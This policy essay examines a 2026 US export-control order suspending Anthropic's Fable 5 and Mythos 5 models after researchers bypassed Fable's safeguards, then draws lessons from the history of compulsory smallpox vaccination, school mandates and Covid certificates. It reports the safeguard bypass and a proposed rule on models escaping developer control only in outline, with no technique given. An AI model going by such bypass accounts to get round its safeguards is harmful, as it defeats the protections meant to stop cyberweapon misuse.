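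Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On Friday 12 June officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline, according to Fortune (2026). A source familiar with Anthropic told the magazine that the government had not previously indicated that it considered Fable a threat.

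Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether abroad or in the United States, and made no exception for Anthropic's staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by midnight it had disabled both models worldwide. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

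On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in over 99 per cent of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to its most capable new models, tell them quickly about significant bypasses, and dedicate staff and computing power to joint research. Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos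 5*). Four weeks earlier, the administration had said it was not creating a licensing system, which would also involve government approval.

### A licence requirement imposed by letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of sensitive technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. To make a new public rule, the Bureau usually publishes a proposal and invites comments. It can avoid this delay by sending an "is informed" letter, in which it privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for some kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately.

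Officials have used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) says it was also the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

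Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Commerce had cited a rule on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to people of every foreign nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would assist. Commerce also cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

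The main legal dispute is whether someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export. Sending the model's weights abroad would probably count. But a user of Fable only sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer back, while the weights stay where they are. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. However, the Bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

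Commerce could reply that remote users can extract the technology. A rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from the machine-readable form of a program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes the machine-readable form. The possibility of slow and difficult extraction therefore does not seem to be enough for the rule to apply.

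Rozenshtein suggests Commerce could also argue that an answer useful for building a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. But the letter restricted the models as a whole, without mentioning particular kinds of answer. To defend a complete ban on this basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from ordinary ones. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted it.

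### The two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, who had by then left his post as White House AI adviser, made the government's case on X the day after the order. He said a partner trusted by both sides had shown that users could get past the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's hacking abilities, and he described the danger as that of a working cyberweapon. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. The government then acted "reluctantly", Sacks said, and would lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the problem, according to Tom's Hardware.

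Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. It reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software weaknesses, and that every model it tested could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. Anthropic also said that no developer can make a model completely resistant to such techniques, so requiring withdrawal for any narrow flaw would halt almost all new releases.

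Neither side is neutral. Sacks had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture the previous October, and Anthropic was defending its main product shortly before a planned stock market listing. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, which supports Sacks's account of the alleged refusal. Anthropic did not mention such a request in its 12 June statement.

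The evidence on how serious the gap was favours Anthropic, though most of it comes from the company itself. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has paraphrased them fairly, that is a striking concession. But strong safeguards can still have a serious gap, and Anthropic did consider this one worth closing.

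### Whether officials had announced the rule

The export regulations were public, but no published rule defined how serious a flaw had to be before the government would require a withdrawal, so Anthropic could not have checked Fable against such a standard before releasing it. The Cato Institute noted that AI companies had not planned for export controls on access to their models, because hardly anyone had discussed the possibility.

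Cato treats this as a failure of prospectivity, the requirement that rules apply only to later conduct. The criticism is partly right. The order defeated plans that customers and the company had made based on their understanding of the law. But it restricted only future access, and Commerce did not fine Anthropic for releasing Fable, so it was not strictly retroactive. The failure of publicity was clearer, since the public learned of the order from Anthropic and not from the government.

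The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, argued that the letter created exactly the kind of mandatory preclearance that the executive order of 2 June had ruled out. That argument goes too far, because the executive order did not change the Commerce Department's existing powers. But a developer that had read the executive order could reasonably have expected a request for cooperation followed by up to 30 days of testing, not a 90-minute deadline.

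### Comparable models and how officials treated them

Anthropic's results make GPT-5.5 and several other models comparable to Fable in what users could obtain through the flaw. But Fable differed in what its safeguards were holding back, because no rival had publicly released a model with Mythos's abilities behind safeguards. An official might reasonably worry that a small gap in those safeguards would lead to a larger one. This is the best argument for treating Fable differently, but the government would have had to show that the gap was likely to widen. According to Anthropic, testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before release without finding a way to defeat them broadly.

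Commerce placed no similar controls on other companies' models, and Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that it reportedly had no plans to. But officials did ask OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW. If OpenAI agreed and Anthropic refused, asking one and ordering the other fits the enforcement pyramid, which starts with persuasion. Still, the requests were not equally demanding, because taking a model away from people who already depend on it is more disruptive than disappointing people who are waiting for one.

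It is harder to explain why the order covered Mythos 5. The reported flaw was in Fable's safeguards, while Mythos users were partners whom Anthropic had already vetted and deliberately given fewer safeguards. There was no obvious reason to apply a rule aimed at the flaw to them. The government seems to have recognised this when it reopened Mythos to American organisations four days before it reopened Fable.

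### The reasons officials gave

According to Anthropic, Commerce did not describe its specific security concern in the letter. The fullest explanation came from Sacks, who posted it on social media after leaving his government role. A developer, court or rival cannot easily hold the government to reasons that a former official gave on its behalf. Cato and R Street both quote security experts who thought the model's answers were more useful to defenders than to attackers.

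There are grounds to suspect that the order had an improper motive. Miller (2026) reports in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the defence department reaffirmed the designation in the first week of June. When the Commerce order followed, Hegseth publicly celebrated it as proof that expelling the company had been right. Lin later found that the defence department's actions in February and March were retaliatory.

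That finding does not extend to the Commerce Department. The department acted on a report from a credible outsider and lifted the order after Anthropic closed the gap, as Sacks had said it would. An administration bent on damaging the company could have kept the restriction for longer. On the public evidence, both a real security concern and existing hostility to Anthropic could have contributed to the order. Publishing the technical reasons would have helped show how much each contributed.

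### Who could have reviewed the order

Anthropic could have sued, but the courts were unlikely to act in time. In the supply-chain case, it asked the Washington appeals court for an emergency suspension on 11 March, and the court refused 28 days later, on 8 April. The whole Commerce order lasted 18 days. The final ruling in the supply-chain case came 200 days after Anthropic filed it.

Anthropic therefore had to negotiate with the department that had issued the order instead of having the order reviewed. During the negotiations, its models were offline and its rivals' were not. It made several promises that went well beyond repairing the flaw. These may be good policy, and Anthropic presented many of them as a continuation of earlier work with the government. But a firm in that position has little power to refuse, so its agreement is weak evidence that it considered the outcome fair. Customers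 had even less influence because they had no part in the negotiations.

### Secrecy and speed

Some secrecy was justified, since publishing the technique would have helped anyone who wanted to misuse it. That reason does not apply to the order's legal basis or the standard the model had failed to meet. Just Security suggested that Commerce publish the nature of the threat, the steps needed to remove it, and how likely other models were to have the same weakness. Commerce could have done this without revealing the technique. Keeping a letter secret can help officials stop a shipment of chips without alerting the buyer, but it serves much less purpose when a service used by millions of people becomes unavailable in an evening.

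The order's speed is easier to defend, at least in principle. If officials believed Sacks's account, each hour of access gave attackers more opportunity, and officials could not have waited weeks for a hearing. Yet the repair and the government's review took eighteen days, so a 90-minute deadline left Anthropic no practical option but withdrawal. On the first day, officials could have had government testers try the technique on two or three rival models. If Anthropic's results are right, these tests would have shown that a foreign attacker who lost access to Fable could get the same help elsewhere, including from a Chinese model.

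The order was also poorly suited to an emergency. R Street observed that an American user could still have passed the model's answers to a foreigner, and that users can easily disguise their location. Anthropic could not sort people by nationality, so it had to exclude American users whom the order did not cover. Rozenshtein noted that even if the order had restricted only the weights, Anthropic might have lost some of the foreign researchers it needed to fix the flaw. A temporary order to block security-related requests on Fable would have been narrower and, if the block held, probably more effective.

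### The critics and the public

The critics came from different political traditions, but Cato and Rozenshtein had already filed briefs for Anthropic in the supply-chain case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Readers can still check the critics' objections against the published letter. The critics also disagreed on some points. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was at least plausible, while R Street objected to controlling a cloud service in this way at all and warned that firms respond to arbitrary rules by gaming them or complying selectively.

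Others put some of the blame on Anthropic. Yann LeCun, a former head of AI research at Meta, said that Amodei's "fear mongering" had brought the order on the company. Adam Thierer of R Street agreed that Anthropic had encouraged far-reaching controls, but still considered the order a serious politicisation of AI. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports both reactions. A company that asks for regulation is not obliged to accept every form of it. Two days before the letter, Amodei had proposed a power to block models and, in the same essay, called for safeguards against political favouritism.

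Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed the danger of relying too heavily on certain models, and European politicians used it to argue for their own technology. The order directly affected these governments and their citizens, though they had no say in it, and some had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. A White House spokesman replied that the administration was balancing innovation with security concerns that also affected America's allies.

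In a Verasight poll, 81 per cent of Americans favoured a power to block risky models. The poll began six days after the order and ended the day before Commerce lifted it. People who favour the power can still agree with most of the criticism of how officials used it. Cato and Rozenshtein wanted Congress to set the standards and the procedure, and Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

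The poll cannot show whether the order raised or lowered trust in the government. Verasight would have needed to ask the same people, or a similar sample, the same question beforehand, and even then other news could have caused a change. Comparing respondents who had heard of the order with those who had not would not settle this, because people who follow AI news probably already held different opinions. A better design would give a random half of the sample a neutral account of the order, then ask everyone how much they trust the government to regulate AI. That would measure the effect of learning about the order, but not the effect of losing access to a model.

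### Procedures proposed since June

Anthropic and California have since proposed more definite rules for how officials can stop a dangerous model. Their proposals differ most on whether a judge acts before or after the shutdown.

| Procedure | What officials must show | Who decides | When a court is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's June letter | A national-security ground under export law | The Commerce Department | Afterwards, if somebody sues |
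| Anthropic's draft federal bill | A foreseeable danger in the near future, with losses above $1 billion or over 50 people killed or badly hurt | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Before the model goes offline |
| California's recommendation | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control | State officials | While the order is already in effect |

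Anthropic's bill would allow a suspension only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could seek one. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A judge with no stake in the dispute would then assess the evidence, which was the most obvious step missing from the June procedure.

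The bill's threshold is open to criticism because the company that wrote it would benefit from it. On Anthropic's account of the flaw, the June order would have failed the test easily. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents leading laboratories have recently disclosed caused harm on such a scale. The test concerns future risk, so it could still be met, but this record suggests that the power would rarely be used. The threshold could also produce odd results, because a flaw almost certain to cause $900 million of damage would fall short, while a small chance of a $2 billion loss might qualify, depending on how a judge interpreted "foreseeable".

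Waiting for a judge could also waste valuable hours. Courts can issue temporary orders quickly, but a judge without technical training would depend heavily on the evaluators. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so states would be less able to act if the Commerce Department did not.

California's experts would accept a greater risk of mistakes to allow faster shutdowns, which a court would review only after they had begun. Random Length News reports that the state would also require developers to prepare verified ways to shut down their models. This would make an emergency order easier to obey. The proposed duty to use the least restrictive measure would probably have kept Mythos 5 available in June, since Anthropic had already vetted its users.

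However, a mistaken order would harm users before any judge reviewed it. If review took as long as the emergency motion in the supply-chain case, a model could be offline for a month on bad evidence. California officials are also as susceptible to political motives as federal officials. Newsom has presented the plan as a contrast with a federal government that lets companies police themselves, so a developer close to that government might doubt that California would treat it equally. Finally, California would be interrupting a service that people in the other 49 states rely on, and those people can't vote for the officials who would make the decision.

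Amodei's outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), would let the government step in earlier. Developers would face compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside their laboratories, and the government could block a risky training run. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

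Stopping a model during training doesn't take away a tool that hospitals or businesses already depend on. But the evidence is weaker at that stage. In June, Anthropic and the government disagreed about a finished model that both could test, and disputes over predictions about an unfinished one would be even harder to settle. Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The waiting period doesn't fit that description well, because it would first affect whichever company had the strongest model. The charge is more plausible for the assessments and resident evaluators, whose cost would weigh more heavily on a challenger just above any exemption threshold.

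## Compulsory vaccination and the right to refuse

The proposals for stopping a dangerous model mostly concern how officials should issue an order. Deciding what to do about someone who keeps refusing to obey is harder. England dealt with that problem for half a century after 1853, when Parliament first required parents to have their babies vaccinated against smallpox. Parliament tried a single fine, then repeated fines, then an exemption that was hard to get, and finally one that was easy to get.

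### From a single fine to repeated fines

The Poor Law Guardians, elected local boards that ran relief for the destitute, had offered free vaccination since 1840. Under the 1853 Act, parents who failed to have a baby vaccinated within three months risked a single fine or prison term. The Guardians had neither the money nor the inclination to enforce this, according to *Anti-Condescensionism*, the London Review of Books' review of historian Nadja Durbach's book on resistance to compulsory vaccination.

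In 1867 Parliament ordered the Guardians to prosecute parents who did not have their children vaccinated. Courts could now fine the same parents repeatedly, increasing the fine each time, until they had the child vaccinated. Even John Simon, the government's chief medical officer, seems to have disliked these repeated fines (Porter and Porter, 1988, *The Politics of Prevention*). From 1871 every local authority also had to have a vaccination officer.

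The table shows how many infants went unvaccinated under these laws and the later exemptions. The national figures come from Newsom Kerr's *An ‘arsenal for the supply of ammunition for the defence of vaccination’* (2025). The Leicester figures are calculated from a newspaper report in Ross's *Leicester and the Anti-Vaccination Movement 1853-1889* (1967).

| Place and date | Infants not vaccinated | Law at the time |
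|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1873 | Under 5% | Repeated fines, compulsory officers |
| Leicester, 1873 | 16% of births | The same |
| Leicester, 1883 | 64% of births | The same |
| England and Wales, end of the century | About a third | Exemption through a magistrate from 1898 |
| England and Wales, 1907 | About 30% | Exemption by written declaration introduced |
| England and Wales, 1912 | About 50% | The same |
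| England and Wales, 1920s | About 55% | The same |

The Leicester shares include babies who died before anyone could vaccinate them, so they overstate refusal and are not directly comparable with the national ones.

Strict enforcement seems to have worked at first, although fear after the national smallpox epidemic of 1871 and 1872 may explain much of the high uptake in 1873. In Leicester, vaccination later collapsed even as prosecutions rose from 2 in 1869 to 1,154 in 1881. The prosecutions did not restore compliance, but this doesn't prove that they drove parents away, because more refusals also lead to more prosecutions. Leicester's parents also had reason to doubt vaccination, because the epidemic killed 314 people there even though the town's medical officer reported that staff had attended diligently to vaccination.

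Leicester's courts sent parents to prison 61 times between 1869 and 1884. Many could have paid a fine instead, but Ross reports that most went deliberately.

### How fines became a class grievance

Rich parents who objected to vaccination could almost buy the right to refuse it by paying repeated fines. Suppose each fine was ten shillings. Ten fines would cost a labourer earning 20 shillings a week five weeks' income, but a lawyer earning 200 shillings a week only half a week's. The lawyer could keep paying for years, while the labourer would run out of money, and officials would then auction his belongings or a court would send him to prison. This disparity helps explain why working-class opponents called the Acts "class legislation".

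Durbach's account suggests that the vaccination itself was also unequal. Poor families had to use public vaccinators, who cut the baby's arm with a lancet and rubbed in material from another child's sores. Parents had to bring the baby back eight days later so the vaccinator could collect material for the next child. This method could spread disease, and in 1871 a surgeon told a parliamentary committee about two sets of cases in which it had transmitted syphilis. Better-off families went to private doctors, who used material from calves or from a child whose background the family knew. Fines in proportion to income would therefore have removed only part of the grievance. Safer vaccination for the poor might have done more, but calf material did not become standard until the 1890s.

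Local anti-vaccination leagues raised money to pay resisters' fines and harassed the auctioneers who sold the resisters' goods. A fine deters much less when neighbours pay it, and each prosecution gave the leagues another case to publicise.

Class does not explain all of the resistance, since well-off libertarians such as the sociologist Herbert Spencer objected to compulsion on principle. A reviewer in the London Review of Books also thinks Durbach relies too much on the movement's own rhetoric about an oppressive state, because Parliament eventually gave way to the movement. But the consequences of refusal did fall harder on poorer people, and officials could have foreseen this.

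### Leicester's alternative

On 23 March 1885, at least 80,000 people joined a protest in Leicester, with delegates from more than fifty towns. The crowd hanged an effigy of Edward Jenner, the doctor who had introduced the vaccine. The Times reported that more than 5,000 people in the town faced summonses and that the courts were hearing 45 cases a week. At that rate, the courts would have needed more than two years to hear the existing cases. The next year, voters gave opponents of compulsion a majority on the Board of Guardians.

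By then Leicester had another way to control smallpox. From 1877 its health officials concentrated on finding cases quickly, isolating patients in hospital, quarantining their contacts and disinfecting their homes. Under a local Act of 1879, householders and doctors who wilfully failed to notify the town of a case faced a penalty of up to £10. The town had therefore replaced one kind of compulsion with another, but the new duties applied only where someone had an infectious disease, and they did not require parents to risk injuring a healthy baby.

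The "Leicester Method" still relied on vaccination. Glover explained in *Small-Pox and Vaccination at Leicester* (1894) that the town revaccinated its medical officer, inspectors and nurses, and the other people in a patient's home. The law didn't require those contacts to accept, but Glover thought the town could compel them by other means. Sharma, Sharma and Singh place the method in the history of ring vaccination, in which health workers vaccinate the people around each case, in *Etymologia* (2024).

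Among Leicester's smallpox patients, 1 of 178 vaccinated people died (about 0.6 per cent), compared with 19 of 153 unvaccinated people (about 12 per cent), according to *Progress in Medicine*, a medical review. Opponents of vaccination objected to such comparisons because the two groups could differ in age, health and class. Such differences could explain part of the gap in death rates, but they would have to be very large to explain all of it.

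Isolation was also limited by hospital capacity. *Rise and Growth of Vaccination Law* (Stephens, 1904) recounts a Royal Commission on vaccination's warning that hospitals adequate in an ordinary year could be far too small in an epidemic.

Gloucester's Guardians stopped prosecuting parents in 1887, and within a decade nearly 85 per cent of the city's children were unvaccinated. In 1896 smallpox infected at least 1,981 people there and killed 434. The Guardians resumed enforcement, and a committee carried out nearly 35,000 vaccinations and revaccinations in two months, in a city of 42,000. Opponents had urged people to avoid the isolation hospital and nurse patients at home. Leicester had fewer vaccinated infants than the law required but a system for containing cases, while Gloucester had neither widespread vaccination nor such a system when the epidemic began. A comparison of only two towns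 can't show how much of the difference in their outcomes was due to luck.

Gloucester's conversion to vaccination did not last either. Anti-vaccination candidates won every contested seat on the council and the Board of Guardians at the next election. By the 1920s, more than 80 per cent of the city's infants were again unvaccinated.

### Whether exemption saved the policy or ended it

The Royal Commission sat from 1889 to 1896, and many Guardians used its appointment as a reason to stop prosecuting. The law had already lapsed in about 120 towns and districts, according to the *Biographical Memoir of Mr. Wm. Tebb*, but this is an admiring account of a leading campaigner, so the figure may be too high. Most of the commissioners wanted to keep compulsion but spare parents who honestly objected, and two rejected compulsion altogether.

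Parliament created the exemption in 1898. Parents had to satisfy two justices or a magistrate that they "conscientiously believed" vaccination would harm their child. A sincere belief was enough, even if it was mistaken. Francis Bond, a Gloucestershire medical officer who ran a society to defend vaccination, supported the change, hoping it would deprive the anti-vaccination movement of martyrs and that the trouble of applying would deter parents who were merely indifferent.

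The authorities issued more than 200,000 exemption certificates within months, yet the number of successful vaccinations rose modestly for a few years. This could be because many of the exempted parents had already been refusing vaccination. A smallpox outbreak between 1901 and 1904 may also have persuaded some parents, so the exemption may not explain the whole increase. The exemption also did not end complaints of unfairness. Fara's *The Original Anti-Vaxxers* reports that magistrates often rejected applications outright, which deepened working-class resentment.

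In 1907 Parliament replaced the hearing with a written declaration. The declaration cost between one shilling and one shilling and sixpence, according to *The Surreptitious Abolition of Compulsory Vaccination* (1907), an article opposing the change. Newsom Kerr argues that avoiding vaccination was then easier than complying.

That difference matters most for indifferent parents. Suppose vaccination took a parent four hours, a court hearing took six hours and a declaration took one. A parent with no strong view would choose vaccination over a hearing, but a declaration over vaccination. A parent who feared for the child's life would choose either a hearing or a declaration over vaccination. The 1898 rule would therefore exempt only the frightened parent, while the 1907 rule would exempt both.

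The fall in vaccination, from about 70 to 50 per cent of infants in five years, fits this reasoning. *The British Attitude Towards Vaccination Laws* (1913), by an anonymous writer, blamed the "comfortable and easy path" around the law. But formal objections by parents exempted only about a quarter of newborns. Some of the other unvaccinated babies had presumably died or were awaiting vaccination, and the parents of the rest had probably ignored the law without claiming an exemption, so weak enforcement probably contributed too.

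McPherson (2021), in *War of conscience*, dates the end of effective compulsion to the 1898 clause, but vaccinations rose afterwards, which suggests a later date. The 1898 exemption probably prolonged the policy in places where prosecution had become politically impossible, and the second exemption ended it in practice, though Parliament did not repeal the law until the 1940s. This judgement is uncertain, because the 1906 election had brought many opponents of compulsion into Parliament, and a government that kept the magistrates' hearings might have faced renewed resistance.

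After 1907, the main anti-vaccination league lost donations and its members became less active. Arthur Drury, a vaccinator who campaigned against the league, said it was suffering from a "want of persecution". Prosecutions had apparently helped sustain the organised movement, as Bond believed. But vaccination kept falling as the movement faded, so most of the later decline in vaccination probably came from indifference rather than campaigning.

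Defenders of compulsory vaccination had expected the exemption to cause a large increase in smallpox. That didn't happen, partly because the strains that reached England in the early twentieth century were unusually mild. The same exemption could have been disastrous with the smallpox that struck Gloucester.

### Jacobson v. Massachusetts

American courts considered compulsory vaccination in the same period. In 1902, during a smallpox outbreak, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to be vaccinated unless they had been successfully vaccinated in about the past five years. State law set a fine of $5 for adults who refused. Henning Jacobson, a Lutheran minister, refused because vaccination had made him seriously ill as a child and he had seen his son suffer from it too. A court fined him $5 and ordered him held until he paid.

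In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court upheld the fine by seven votes to two. Justice John Marshall Harlan reasoned that liberty does not include a right to act regardless of the harm to others, and that a community may protect itself against an epidemic. Jacobson had offered to prove that vaccination was dangerous and ineffective. Harlan replied that when medical opinions conflict, the legislature may choose between them, and a jury need not decide the matter again in every case.

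The court also set limits. A health measure must have a "real or substantial relation" to protecting the public, and officials may not use it arbitrarily or go far beyond what safety requires. Harlan added that vaccinating an adult whose health made it dangerous could be "cruel and inhuman in the last degree", and that courts could protect such a person. Jacobson had not shown that this applied to him. The case involved only one small fine, so the judges did not decide whether a state could vaccinate someone by force or fine him every month until he complied.

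The ruling concerns normative legitimacy under American constitutional law, and it could not make Jacobson's neighbours accept the order. It also supports sudden executive action less strongly than its deference to government may suggest. The Massachusetts legislature had already authorised local boards to order vaccination and fixed the penalty, and the board's order applied throughout the city. The Commerce Department's private letter to Anthropic had fewer of these features.

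### School mandates and their exits

Most modern childhood mandates are conditions for attending school. In 2015 California abolished exemptions based on personal belief, leaving medical exemptions for children who attended school. Vaccination among new pupils rose, but the change also led more parents to seek other ways to refuse. Medical exemptions rose from a very low base as some parents found doctors willing to sign them, and in 2019 legislators gave state health officials the power to review them. Parents could also teach their children at home, which is much easier for a family that can live on one income, so wealthier families again had more freedom to refuse.

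The policy researchers Katie Attwell and Adam Hannah compared California with Australia, Italy and France, which also tightened their childhood vaccination mandates in the 2010s. Australia withheld family payments, Italy fined parents and excluded young children from nursery, and France made more vaccines compulsory for nursery and school. Attwell and Hannah found that these governments were responding to both political pressure and a practical need to raise uptake. A stricter mandate is therefore not in itself evidence that milder measures had failed.

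Attwell and Hannah (2026), in *More Convergence on Coercion*, revisit vaccine mandates after the pandemic, during which many governments added them for Covid-19 vaccines. They report that California's childhood mandates hardened parents' views, whether they accepted vaccines or refused them. They expect governments to use mandates again and want research on how to reduce the harm and on whether vaccination has recovered better since the pandemic in countries with mandates. Attwell discloses a research grant from the vaccine manufacturer Sanofi, although these conclusions are not very favorable to mandates.

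Countries can achieve high vaccine uptake without compulsion. Of 30 European countries, 17 had no childhood mandate in 2024, according to Robert Dingwall's *Public Health and American Exceptionalism* (Social Science Space, 2025). Dingwall, a sociologist, credits Britain's high uptake to nurses who visit families with young children. He thinks mandates add little where such services work well, but may help where they don't. British parents give up some privacy, since a family that keeps refusing visits may attract official attention.

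Florida is now trying to remove some of its vaccine mandates. In September 2025 the state's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, promised to end all of them, saying each one "drips with disdain and slavery". KFF Health News' *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida* reports that no legislator filed a bill in 2026 to repeal all the mandates, and that in April the Republican speaker of the state House refused to take up the issue. In a 2025 national poll, 81 per cent of parents supported school vaccine requirements.

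The health department can still act alone on four vaccines, including those for chickenpox and hepatitis B, because an agency rule, not a statute, requires them. In August 2026 it proposed dropping these requirements and adding an exemption for moral or ethical beliefs, but it had abandoned the exemption by the end of September. At a hearing in October, Ladapo argued that another person's illness "cannot supersede" a parent's right to decide. A seven-year-old cancer survivor said she had depended on her classmates' vaccinations when chemotherapy weakened her immune system. Central Florida Public Media's *Florida residents weigh in on state’s proposal to drop vaccine mandates* (2026) reports both arguments and notes that 91 per cent of Florida's kindergartners were fully vaccinated, below the recommended 95 per cent.

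The Florida Academy of Family Physicians then challenged the repeal before an administrative court. It argues that the department has a legal duty to secure children's vaccination, offered no new medical evidence and missed a 180-day deadline by 45 days. In late October the department said its timetable depended on the outcome, according to WLRN's *State hits pause on plans to remove school vaccine mandates* (2026). The dispute shows that withdrawing a protection can raise questions of legitimacy, as imposing one can.

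Ladapo expects the health system to grow stronger if parents choose for themselves whether to vaccinate. England's experience after 1907 counts against relying on choice alone, though Britain's later success shows that a voluntary system can work. Dingwall doubts that Florida would pay for the services such a system requires, or that parents there would tolerate the visits involved.

### Setting penalties and exemptions for AI developers

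The English record shows that repeating a fixed fine widens the gap between those who can afford it and those who can't. If a regulator imposed California's maximum fine of $1 million every month, a developer with annual revenue of $500 million would lose 2.4 per cent of it in a year. A developer with $20 billion would lose 0.06 per cent and might treat the fine as a running cost. The English record can't be used to determine the right size for a fine, because epidemics, enforcement and public opinion changed along with the law.

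Repeated penalties make most sense when the harm continues. A developer leaves officials uninformed each day it withholds an incident report, so a daily fine has a clear purpose. Repeating a fine for a single unsafe release would be harder to justify once the developer had withdrawn the model.

Rising penalties also work better on companies that are reluctant to comply than on those that refuse on principle. Anthropic's refusal to drop its restrictions on military use, whatever its merits, showed that a company can act like a conscientious objector and win sympathy, even from rivals' employees, when officials punish it. After a second or third refusal, a regulator would do better to take the dispute to a public hearing than to impose the same fine again. If the danger is urgent, the regulator could seek a court order to stop the release in the meantime.

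England's two exemptions are the clearest guide. Getting an exemption should take more effort than ordinary compliance, so that only those with a serious objection apply, but less than enduring years of prosecution. The effort should not depend mainly on money. A developer could be required to publish an application that explains its objection and proposes another safeguard, which an independent panel would test.

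Leicester's example suggests that what objectors offer to do instead matters more than how sincere their objection is. A developer that feared leaks might ask to show auditors its files in a secure room instead of sending copies, and a regulator could accept if the auditors could still do their work. Saying that it believes audits are harmful should not be enough to exempt a developer. One family's exemption from vaccination slightly raises the risk of an outbreak, whereas exempting one of six leading developers would leave a sixth of them outside the rule.

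## What Covid-19 showed about mandates and about officials who broke the rules

England's vaccination records show how many parents obeyed the law, but not how compulsion changed their opinion of the authorities. Researchers could study both during the Covid-19 pandemic, because governments published daily vaccination counts and survey teams questioned the same people repeatedly. A mandate can affect what people do now, what they are willing to do later, and how much they trust the authority that imposed it, and it can improve one of these while worsening another. Compulsion often raised vaccination within weeks, even though many people felt worse about being vaccinated if the government required it. One of the best-documented losses of trust followed one official's conduct.

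### Covid certificates and vaccination

In 2021 several governments began requiring people to show a Covid certificate before entering places such as restaurants and concert halls. The certificate proved vaccination, a recent negative test or recovery from the disease. This requirement was milder than a vaccine mandate because unvaccinated people could still get in with a negative test.

Mills and Rüttenauer (2021), in *The impact of mandatory COVID-19 certificates on vaccine uptake*, estimated how many extra doses the certificates produced in six countries. They used a method called synthetic control because many governments introduced certificates when infections were rising, which also makes people seek vaccination, so a before-and-after comparison could not isolate the effect of the certificates. For France, the method uses an average of countries without certificates, weighted to closely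 match France in vaccination, infections, other restrictions, age and income in the weeks before the rule. This average estimates what would have happened in France without certificates. If the average is 4,000 doses a day per million people and France gives 6,000, the estimated effect of the certificates is 2,000 doses a day per million people.

The table gives the final estimates from the University of Oxford's *COVID-19 certificates may boost vaccine uptake in countries with below average coverage* (2021). They cover the 20 days before each rule took effect and the 40 days after.

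| Country | Start of the rule in 2021 | Extra doses per million people | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 29 July (reintroduced) | 243,151 | Below-average uptake |
| France | 9 August | 127,823 | Below-average uptake |
| Italy | 6 August | 66,382 | Below-average uptake |
| Switzerland | 13 September | 64,952 | Below-average uptake |
| Germany | 23 August | No significant increase | Higher uptake; rules varied by region |
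| Denmark | 21 April | No significant increase | Vaccine in short supply |

The French figure amounts to about 13 extra doses per 100 people. People got more than two-fifths of those doses before the rule took effect, in preparation for it. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because an earlier version of the analysis put the French gain at less than a third of the final estimate. Italy also opened vaccination to younger teenagers that August, which may explain part of its increase, but not the rise among people in their twenties.

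People seem to have gotten vaccinated when the rule affected something they wanted to do. Switzerland first required certificates only for nightclubs and events with more than 1,000 people, and vaccination rose mainly among those under 20. When it extended the rule to restaurants and leisure activities, vaccination also rose among people in their thirties and forties.

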